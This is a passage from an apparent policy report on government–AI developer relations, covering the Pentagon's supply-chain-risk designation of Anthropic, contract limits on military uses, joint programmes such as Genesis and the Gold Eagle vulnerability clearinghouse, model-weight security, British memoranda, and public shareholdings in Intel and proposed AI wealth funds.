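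Judges also ask whether officials followed the required steps. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department could act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a hearing beforehand, and found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures officials had considered. Michael's email of 4 March is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's formal finding, a day earlier, that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Michael thought a signed contract was close, and that would have been a less intrusive measure.

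The last question is whether the government was punishing speech. A supplier must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. If it does, the government must prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin cited Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

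The best evidence for the D.C. Circuit's view is that Hegseth threatened on 24 February to designate Anthropic if it did not accept the term, two days before Amodei publicly refused. Lin replied that the threat came only after the dispute had reached the press. The refusal could plausibly explain why the department stopped using Claude, but it does not explain a ban on all commercial dealings with military suppliers. Neither statute authorises that ban, and it did nothing to make the department's own systems safer.

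Courts give officials considerable deference on national security, which helps explain the different results. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference during an active military conflict. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* sensibly proposes that judges should defer to officials' expert judgement, but not to a reason that officials invented to hide the real one.

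### Should a supplier be able to limit lawful uses?

The government's case rests on democratic control. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws, and courts decide what those laws permit, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier adds its own limits, a commander may have to check several companies' policies before using tools that the public has paid for. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits if officials called the company in real time to ask, but no military could accept that arrangement in the middle of an attack.

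Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, frames the problem as uncertainty. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the administration, and he filed a brief supporting the department. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects when it supplies an essential system and keeps control over lawful military uses. The department cited an instance when an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection, and there is no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop the operation, but a commander might still reasonably worry about what the company would do next time.

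On the other side, a company that sells to the government does not agree to sell it everything it may lawfully want. An engineering firm can build barracks and decline to build prisons. Anthropic also had a technical reason for restricting use, since it knew its model's faults better than the customer did. A manufacturer can say its engine is unsafe above a certain speed without taking authority away from the driver. And "lawful" is an uncertain limit while there is little law on military AI and the executive branch interprets much of it in secret.

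Neither side disputes that the department could have chosen another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. As Notice & Comment observes, the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used security statute instead. Democratic control therefore justifies ending the contract, and perhaps telling contractors not to build Claude into weapons, but not damaging the company's unrelated business.

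More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling gives the war secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

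Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but a developer that believes a model is unsafe for some task now has a reason to keep quiet in later negotiations, or to avoid government work from the start. The department then either gets worse information about the product or has fewer products to choose from. The deterrent is not absolute, though. OpenAI obtained written limits on the same subjects after seeing what happened to Anthropic, perhaps because the department needed a replacement quickly.

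### One disputed use under three kinds of rule

Suppose an intelligence unit buys location data from a company that collects it from phone apps. The unit wants a model to list everyone who attended a series of protests and work out where they live. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court generally required police to get a warrant before demanding a person's location history from a phone company. Government lawyers have argued that buying data on the open market is different. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate did not pass it. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" might therefore let the unit use the model this way.

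| | Usage policy | Contract clause | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible wording | Customers may not use the model for mass surveillance of Americans | The agency will not use the model to track people in the United States with purchased data, unless a court approves | No agency may buy or analyse Americans' location data without a court order |
| Who can change it | The developer alone, unless the contract fixes the version | Both parties together, though either can decline to renew | Congress and the president, or Congress alone if it overrides a veto |
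| Whom it binds | That developer's customers | The agency that signed | Every agency, whichever model it uses |
| Who could discover a breach | Perhaps nobody, if the developer cannot see the prompts | An inspector general with access to the logs | Inspectors general, congressional committees and courts |
| Likely result of a breach | The developer ends the service | The remedy that the parties agreed, such as suspension of the use | Whatever penalties and rights to sue Congress provides |

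The objection about unelected executives is strongest against the usage policy, because a single company can write and change it. It is much weaker against the contract clause, because an official answerable to the president has agreed to it. But the agency can avoid that clause by switching to another supplier's model, or to an open-weight model that it runs itself. Only the statute protects the people at the protest regardless of which model the unit uses.

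Until Congress acts, the developer and the agency can make most of the useful changes in the contract itself. They can define the forbidden use precisely, with one example of a use that is forbidden and one that is allowed, and name a judge or senior official who can approve exceptions without contacting the company. They can have the inspector general report breaches to both parties without revealing secrets. They can also agree that if the developer refuses to widen the permitted uses, the agency may end the contract after a transition period, but that the refusal alone is not grounds for designating the developer a supply-chain risk. A later war secretary could still invoke the statute, but would have to explain to a court why the department had previously agreed to treat such a refusal as an ordinary commercial disagreement.

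## Running joint research and security programmes

In a joint programme, a government body and a developer both contribute staff, facilities or data to make something that each can use afterwards. Suppose a national laboratory wants a model that predicts how metals crack inside a nuclear reactor. In a joint programme, the laboratory would supply decades of test records and the scientists who understand them, the developer would supply engineers and computing power, and both would have a claim on the finished model. Under a purchase contract, the developer would deliver the software and the laboratory would pay for it. A pledge involves no exchange, because the company carries it out alone.

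### Terms to settle before work starts

In the United States, federal laboratories can do joint research with companies under cooperative research and development agreements, which Congress authorised in the 1980s. Both sides may contribute people, equipment and intellectual property. The company may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the company, which makes it harder to disguise a subsidy as research.

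If laboratory staff invent something during the project, the law also lets the company choose an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use. The government keeps a free licence for its own purposes. The laboratory can keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years.

These rules suit a new alloy better than an AI model, because a developer could train its general model on the laboratory's records and improve a commercial product without anyone making a patentable invention. The agreement therefore needs a separate clause stating which models may be trained on the data, who keeps the adapted model and whether the laboratory can run it after the developer leaves.

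Six choices need an answer in writing:

| Choice | A workable term | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Lead body | One agency, with a named official who can settle disagreements | Several agencies give the developer different instructions |
| Cost split | Each side values its contribution at what it costs to supply | A company counts computing credits at full retail price |
| Intellectual property | Separate rules for inventions, data and trained models | The developer keeps the benefit of public data |
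| Security clearance | A list of roles that need one, and unclassified work for everyone else | Engineers wait months before they can start |
| Publication | A date for results, with a short delay for security or patents | Either side hides a failure |
| Exit | Return or deletion of data, and a working copy for the agency | The project stops when one partner leaves |

The valuation rule can considerably change how much each partner appears to contribute. If a developer offers computing credits with a list price of $10 million that cost it $3 million to provide, and the laboratory spends $7 million on staff and experiments, the public is paying 70% of the real cost. Counting the credits at list price could make the developer look like the larger contributor in a press release.

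### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. It is meant to speed up scientific research by connecting the Energy Department's supercomputers, scientific data and 17 national laboratories with AI models and automated experiments. The department, which leads the work, says its goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

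On 18 December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia. These were memoranda of understanding, so later contracts and research agreements had to set the detailed duties. Google DeepMind offered the laboratories early access to its scientific tools, and Anthropic offered a dedicated engineering team. The department said the mission's products would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should not depend on one supplier's technology.

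The laboratories already had some experience sharing facilities with developers. Under a January 2025 agreement, OpenAI put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from three nuclear weapons laboratories to use. In October 2025 the department announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two supercomputers at Oak Ridge. Reuters reported that the department would host the machines, the companies would provide the equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. An agreement like this should specify who gets priority when both sides need the machines at the same time.

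The order provided no funding. The department announced more than $320 million of investments in December 2025, and a $293 million call for research proposals followed in March 2026. Together these come to about $613 million, excluding the companies' contributions and the wider laboratory budgets. The department also published 26 scientific challenges in February, more than the 20 the order required.

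Agreements, grants and lists of challenges do not show that scientists have discovered anything sooner. The order set a better test by requiring the department to try to demonstrate an initial version of the shared platform on at least one challenge within 270 days, by 21 August 2026. It also requires an annual report on research gains and the results of partnerships, with the first due by 24 November 2026. But the report goes to the president, and the order does not require anyone to publish it. To judge the mission, outsiders would need to see how long comparable projects took with and without the new tools, including projects that failed.

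A smaller project, which began before Genesis, produced a common output, a classifier to detect requests for help building nuclear weapons. Anthropic worked on it with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency could not share its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so government experts wrote a list of warning signs, which Anthropic turned into the classifier.

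Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier had caught about 95% of the harmful requests in a test on artificial conversations, without flagging any harmless ones. In real use, it flagged some harmless discussions of events in the Middle East, so the company added a second check. These are the company's own results, but the design is good because each side contributed knowledge the other lacked and kept its most sensitive information to itself. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other developers.

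### Gold Eagle, the software vulnerability clearinghouse

AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can repair them. Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register text) directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, with voluntary help from AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle.

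The Treasury houses the programme and manages it with the War Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a separate body from CAISI). The launch statement credits companies and open-source groups with helping to build it, but, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* noted, the open-source and infrastructure partners were unnamed. A vulnerability passes through four steps:

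1. Someone reports the flaw through VINCE, an online platform run by a federally funded institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Reporters can give their names or remain anonymous, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026).
2. Software removes duplicate reports, helps check whether the flaw is real and ranks it by urgency.
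3. Government and industry engineers decide what to fix first and work on repairs.
4. The programme passes the validated findings to software makers, agencies and infrastructure operators, who release or install the patches.

Developers can contribute models as well as reports. In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, an official said the search for vulnerabilities would use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The Trump administration had forced Anthropic to take Mythos offline a month earlier.

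At launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but it gave no figures for flaws validated or patched. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found that Gold Eagle's value was still unclear. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, thought it could help if it checked findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. She also warned that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts.

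Without enough analysts, reports pile up. If 300 arrive each day and software removes 60% of them as duplicates or mistakes, 120 remain. If analysts can handle only 50 of those, the backlog grows by 70 a day and reaches 2,100 after a month. Better AI scanning would make it grow faster. Luta Security argues that process has always been a bigger bottleneck than finding bugs, and proposes funding the volunteers who maintain open-source software and making commercial vendors legally liable for flaws.

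Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for the Gold Eagle programme. He told Cybersecurity Dive that private groups were already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had chosen to coordinate this work. The Linux Foundation, IBM with Red Hat, and the security company Chainguard have all started their own projects. But the government knows which systems foreign spies are attacking, so it can help software makers decide which flaws to fix first. This help is a stronger reason for Gold Eagle than scanning, which companies can do themselves.

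The programme also creates a new target, because a thief who broke into Gold Eagle could find unpatched flaws in many products, not just one company's. At launch, officials were still building a way to distribute the information without leaks. They could reduce the danger by sending each partner only the flaws that affect its systems and deleting technical details once a patch is widely installed.

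Companies have legal worries too. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting vulnerabilities. The Treasury's role adds to the concern because the department includes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

The main protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, the act protects companies from some liability, antitrust claims and regulatory enforcement when they share threat information or defensive measures. The firm advises companies to check whether the act covers everything they do through Gold Eagle. Shane Barney, a former federal security official quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to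 Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, wants clearer protection for those that report flaws voluntarily.

The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a senior official had told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Defense One (2026) reported that the House had approved a temporary extension to 11 December as part of a spending package. A company cannot plan a long partnership around protection that Congress extends by only ten weeks. Until Congress passes a longer extension, the Treasury could put confidentiality terms in a participation agreement and promise not to pass reports to bank supervisors, though a contract cannot stop an outsider from suing.

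Moussouris also told Cybersecurity Dive that officials should establish a baseline immediately, or nobody would know whether the programme had helped. A useful baseline would record how long it typically takes to patch a reported flaw, and then to install the patch on most affected systems. Officials should compare flaws of similar severity, since companies usually fix the worst ones faster even without a clearinghouse.

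### Why model security is the strongest case for partnership

A stolen model can harm people who have no connection with its developer, because the developer cannot switch off the thieves' copy. The developer also faces attackers that no ordinary company can match.

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the attackers that a developer's defences could probably stop.

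| Security level | Attackers the defences should stop | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
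| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Developers can probably reach levels 3 and 4 alone, although level 4 could take them years. They can keep fewer copies of the weights, restrict access to them and hire people to attack their defences. Level 5 probably requires help from national security agencies. A company cannot run a government background check on its staff or collect intelligence on a foreign spy agency's plans, and it would struggle to discover whether a state had tampered with its chips before delivery.

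RAND recommends that developers physically limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. If the weights occupy one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and the connection can carry only one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to copy them. This defence takes substantial engineering because a commercial service also has to send answers to millions of customers, and the hardware must let those answers out without opening a faster route for the weights.

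The financial argument for public support is that a developer does not bear the full cost of a theft. Suppose a defence costs $3 billion and cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $5 billion, the defence is worth only $1 billion to the developer, which will not pay for it. If the theft would also cost the public $25 billion, the total benefit is $6 billion, and the defence is worth building. The government could pay part of the cost or require the developer to pay.

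Specialists rate this kind of cooperation highly. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work. Public-private partnerships on AI security ranked sixth for importance but outside the top six for cost-effectiveness. Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. These results support starting with a trusted channel for warnings, which costs less than building secure facilities together.

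Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to developers and governments. They disclosed that Irregular could profit from the recommendations, including the one on partnerships, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The ranking also reflects the views of a small group of people who already work on these problems. The argument about level 5 is stronger evidence than the vote, because it rests on powers and information that companies lack.

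A security programme should therefore spend public money mainly on what companies cannot do or would not pay for. The government could vet staff, share classified warnings and test the defences with its best hackers. The developer would pay for ordinary security up to level 4 and publish a design that its rivals could use, leaving out details that would help a thief. This would not require merging the companies or placing them under a single national project.

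### Britain's memoranda with three developers

The British government has used much looser documents. Its technology department signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. None is legally binding, and none commits the government to buy anything. Much of the wording is about what the two sides will "explore", so it is hard to show that either has failed to do what it agreed.

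| Developer | Main subjects | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI in public services, scientific research and security | In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build a trial assistant for jobseekers on its GOV.UK website |
| OpenAI | AI in justice, defence and education, investment in data centres, and sharing technical information | The Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 staff. OpenAI announced a British data-centre project in September 2025 and paused it in April 2026 |
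| Google DeepMind | Early access to scientific models, an automated materials laboratory, education and safety research | The company agreed a research partnership with the UK AI Security Institute and planned to open the laboratory in 2026 |

The Google DeepMind memorandum is closest to a joint programme, because it names a laboratory and a field of research. Outsiders can ask whether the laboratory has opened and which scientists use it. The OpenAI memorandum covers more subjects but gives the public fewer results to check. When OpenAI paused its data-centre project, citing energy costs and regulation, the government had no remedy under the memorandum.

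Critics focused on the OpenAI memorandum. Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights, called it vague and warned that public data would be very valuable to the company. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, also wanted more detail, including guarantees about where the data would be kept. The memorandum did not hand over any data, but readers could not tell from it what a later agreement might allow.

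Dependence on suppliers develops more slowly. A department that has spent a year designing a service with one company's engineers will find that company's product easier to buy, even if the memorandum promises an open competition. The work that followed the Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda does not prove that either company received special treatment. To make it easier to tell whether a company did, the government could publish the meetings and trials that preceded each contract and give rival bidders the same technical information.

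### Favoured partners, shared staff and public data

Large developers have an advantage in joint programmes because they can lend engineers and computing power for free. A partner may also learn what an agency wants before bidding opens. In Gold Eagle, a security company that helps sort reports could learn about an unpatched flaw in a competitor's product. The Energy Department's long list of partners and its promise of supplier-neutral products reduce the risk of unfair advantage in Genesis. An open call with published criteria would reduce it more, especially if the agency reserved some computing time for universities and small companies.

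Staff exchanges help each side understand the other, but they can divide people's loyalties. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time officers, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta. The US Tech Force, a federal programme, recruits technologists for about two years, and its partner companies include OpenAI, Google and xAI. The June 2026 order expanded the programme for cybersecurity specialists.

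Federal criminal law generally forbids officials to work on a matter that affects their own financial interests without a waiver. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract or dispute that they worked on substantially, though they can often advise the company privately. The law governing the War Department's exchange programme also bars visiting employees from seeing non-public information that would be commercially valuable to their employer. A joint AI programme could apply the same rule to everyone on loan and publish their names, employers and waivers. These rules are more useful than a ban on hiring from industry, which would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models.

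A British public body has already shared data with an AI developer without making the terms of the exchange clear. From 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that detects kidney injury. The data regulator ruled in 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because it had not told patients enough. The hospital got an app in return, but patients had no chance to judge whether the exchange was fair.

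In 2019 the British health department published principles for such deals. They require fair terms and openness, and under them health bodies should not grant exclusive access to raw data. A laboratory in the Genesis Mission could adopt similar terms for its scientific records. It could let a developer train a specialised model on the laboratory's own computers, forbid the use of the records in general commercial models, and keep a copy of the trained model. If the developer later wanted to use the data in a product, the laboratory could negotiate a royalty or free access for public researchers. By then both sides would have a better idea of what the data was worth.

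## Taking a public shareholding

An equity stake, or part-ownership through shares, gives the public a claim on the value of a whole company, whereas a royalty pays the public when one product sells. In recent decades the US government has mostly taken shares in private companies to rescue them, as it did with General Motors and the insurer AIG in the 2008 financial crisis. Since 2025 the Trump administration has also taken shares in companies that were not about to fail, and in 2026 it began discussing stakes in AI developers.

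### What each kind of share allows

Voting shares let their owner help elect directors and approve mergers. Non-voting shares bring the same dividends without the votes. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price agreed now. If that price is $20 and the shares rise to $50, the holder can make $30 on each one, but if they fall to $15, the holder lets the warrant lapse. A golden share gives its holder a veto over specified decisions, regardless of how much the share is worth. A public wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or the public budget, and it can hold any of these.

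| Form | What the state can decide | What it can learn | What it can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | Its portion of any shareholder vote | Mainly what the company tells all shareholders | Dividends, and gains if it sells |
| Non-voting shares | Almost nothing | The same | The same |
| Warrant | Nothing until it buys the shares | Very little | The market price minus the agreed price |
| Golden share | It can block the listed decisions | Advance notice of those decisions, if the terms require it | Usually nothing |
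| Public wealth fund | Depends on its shares and on who may vote them | Depends on its shares | Returns on all its holdings |

Shareholders learn less about a company than officials might hope. Intel reportedly refused investor Richard Paisner's request for internal documents about its 2025 deal with the government because he had shown no credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, according to The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026). Shareholders' votes can also give them less control than they appear to. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors, so even a large block of ordinary shares would not control the board.

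### How the government became an Intel shareholder

In August 2025 President Trump called for the removal of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. The two men then made a deal, under which Intel agreed on 22 August to issue 433.3 million new shares, 9.9% of the company, to the Commerce Department for $8.9 billion. Fortune (2025) calculated that the government had a paper gain of $1.9 billion on the first day, because it paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80.

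The government had already awarded Intel all this money. According to Intel (2025), $5.7 billion came from unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Reuters' *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants* (2025) quotes Tan as saying "I don't need the grant".

In exchange for the shares, the Commerce Department agreed to treat Intel's duties under its main CHIPS agreement as discharged, as far as the law allowed. It also dropped the clawback and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion it had already paid the company. The government therefore gave up conditions that tied its money to particular factories, and received shares that gain value whenever Intel does well, whether or not it builds those factories.

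The US government's shares in Intel carry votes, but the Department of Commerce must generally cast them as Intel's board recommends, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator. If an outside investor tried to replace Intel's directors, the department would generally have to back the existing directors with almost a tenth of the votes. It may vote freely only on proposals that would break the agreement, stop Intel from meeting its obligations under it, or damage Intel's relationship with the government. The department has no seat on the board and no special right to information. These terms contradict both Trump's announcement that the United States "fully owns and controls" a tenth of Intel and early reports that the shares were non-voting.

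The government also received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years. The warrants deter a sale of the business because the new shares would reduce the value of other shareholders' stock.

The government's legal authority for the Intel deal is doubtful. *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay by a former Pentagon official, says Congress has allowed a handful of agencies to hold equity, including the International Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration. It argues that earlier administrations used the CHIPS Act and similar laws to offer grants and loans, and that demanding ownership under them may be illegal. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress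 or a later administration could find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

Paisner sued in March 2026 on Intel's behalf, naming Tan, the directors and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He alleges that the board gave away about $11 billion of stock for nothing meaningful, under government threats, and that the voting terms entrench the directors who approved them. He also says that Intel's law firm had a conflict of interest because it had promised the administration $100 million of free legal work. Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department moved the case from a Delaware court to a federal one in April. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the deal was legal.

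The stake has done very well as an investment. It was worth about $36 billion in late April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). A month later, Benzinga's *What's Going On With Intel Stock Tuesday?* (2026) put the gain at about $43 billion. By comparison, the general CHIPS rule on profit sharing would have capped what Intel owed at 75% of its award, or about $5.9 billion on $7.9 billion of grants.

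This is a single investment in a company whose share price rose, and The Next Web's *US government’s Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B* describes the gain as accidental. The government has been free to sell since late August 2026, but only through large public offerings.

### A veto at US Steel and stakes in quantum computing

In June 2025 the administration let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel in exchange for a golden share. The share pays nothing, but it lets the president block specified decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sending production abroad or closing certain plants early. That September US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Lutnick told the company the president would use his veto, and US Steel dropped the plan. The government kept the operation going without buying anything,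 while the company's owners had to keep running it even though its managers considered it uneconomic.

A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto a sale to a foreign buyer or the transfer of model weights abroad. If the veto also covered releasing a model, the president would have a licensing power that Congress has never granted. Britain has kept its special shares in the defence manufacturers BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce fairly narrow, using them mainly to limit foreign control.

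The administration used the CHIPS Act again in 2026 to take minority stakes in nine quantum-computing companies, according to Quartz. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists IBM and GlobalFoundries among the government's quantum holdings and cites a Cato Institute estimate of roughly 20 federal stakes in all. The total is about 30 deals according to the Council on Foreign Relations essay, which criticizes the administration for publishing few details of how they work.

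### Three proposals for AI developers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, and by July its executives were suggesting that each leading American developer put 5% of its equity into such a fund. Their model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents an annual dividend. According to a report carried by CTV News, Altman had discussed the stake with Trump, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Bernie Sanders. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the stake at 1% to 5% and says the companies would donate the shares.

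News of the 5% offer came the week after OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Even if Altman wanted only to share the gains from AI, he was offering a stake worth tens of billions of dollars to an administration that was deciding how to treat his company's products.

Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced on 2 June 2026, would go much further. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The public would get votes and board seats as well as dividends. Sanders argues that the government could then block decisions that might harm Americans (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Opponents would probably argue in court that the bill takes property without compensation. They might also call it a direct tax, which the Constitution requires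 Congress to divide among the states by population.

Anthropic has floated a "digital dividend", in which the government would tax the AI sector and pay the money to Americans, without taking shares. In June, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out" on the plan for donated stakes.

Trump prefers voluntary stakes. He said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that this would make people like AI better. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for this existed.

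| Proposal | What companies would hand over | Power for the state | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fund | 5% of each leading developer, as a donation | Depends on the terms | Talks reported, but no public sign of a transfer |
| Sanders's bill | Shares equal to half of each of the largest AI companies | Votes and board seats | Congress has not passed it |
| Anthropic's digital dividend | Tax payments | None over company decisions | An idea that would need a statute |

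Donated stakes have become harder to arrange now that companies are listing on the stock market. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June. Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Directors of a listed company who gave away 5% of it would have to justify the gift to many outside shareholders, any of whom could bring a case like Paisner's. The government could buy the shares on the market instead, but Congress would have to provide the money.

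OpenAI has more time because it now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026), and until then it has fewer owners to persuade. An analyst quoted by CTV News thought a government stake before listing could ease investors' worries about regulation. But investors would have reason to feel reassured only if they expected officials to regulate a company more leniently when the government partly owned it.

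### What the public would receive

OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in a funding round it has not yet completed. At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $184 to each of the roughly 340 million US residents. If a fund instead kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value annually, each person would get about $9 a year.

The price is also uncertain. Stan valued OpenAI at about $850 billion in June, which would make a 5% stake worth $125 per resident. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI wanted $1.5 trillion. That gap changes the value of the stake by $15 billion.

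Anthropic has a market price, but it moves quickly. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reported that the company listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a 5% stake was worth $75 billion. Within hours the valuation rose above $2 trillion, making the stake worth over $100 billion, and then the shares fell back. A 5% stake in both companies, valued at $1.25 trillion and $1.5 trillion, would pay each resident about $20 a year.

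Alaska's fund is far larger per person. It holds more than $80 billion for about 740,000 residents, or over $100,000 each, and paid a $1,000 dividend in 2025. The state has added oil revenue to it since the 1970s and spread the money across many kinds of investment. OpenAI's plan would start with a single donation of shares in one industry.

Paying every American $1,000 a year would cost $340 billion annually. To cover this, a $7 trillion fund would have to pay out just under 4.9% of its value each year, which is close to the rate Alaska allows itself. A well-diversified fund could probably sustain that rate for a long time, though perhaps not if it also had to keep up with inflation.

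A fund made up only of AI shares would find it much harder to pay out $340 billion a year. With a 50% stake in each company, it would need companies worth $14 trillion in total to reach $7 trillion, while half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would together be worth about $1.4 trillion. Young developers also have little profit to distribute. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell $340 billion of shares a year, more than four times what Anthropic raised in the largest listing in history. Those sales would push prices down. If the fund's value fell by half, the same payment would take almost 10% of it each year.

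Selling would also weaken the control that Sanders wants. A fund that began with 50% of each company and sold 4.9% of its holding every year would own about 30% after ten years. Unless the companies become very profitable, a government can't fund large dividends from its shares for long and still keep its votes.

### Foreign governments already hold shares

A very small shareholding can give a state considerable influence over a company. Chinese officials use "special management shares", typically about 1% of a company or one of its subsidiaries, to gain influence over internet businesses. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. This gives the Chinese state more formal influence over that subsidiary's board than the US government has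 over Intel's with a 9.9% stake.

France has invested more conventionally, with its public investment bank, Bpifrance, joining private investors in funding Mistral, the country's leading AI developer. Bpifrance holds a small minority stake, partly to keep a European alternative to American models. The French armed forces also use Mistral's technology, so the state has the same overlapping roles as the US government, though in a much smaller company than OpenAI.

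Gulf states own parts of American developers. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. These holdings are mainly financial, but they can still bring influence. In a memo that *Wired* published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the prospect of further money could give Gulf investors soft power that would be hard to resist later. A US government stake would create the same problem if the developer hoped for further investment.

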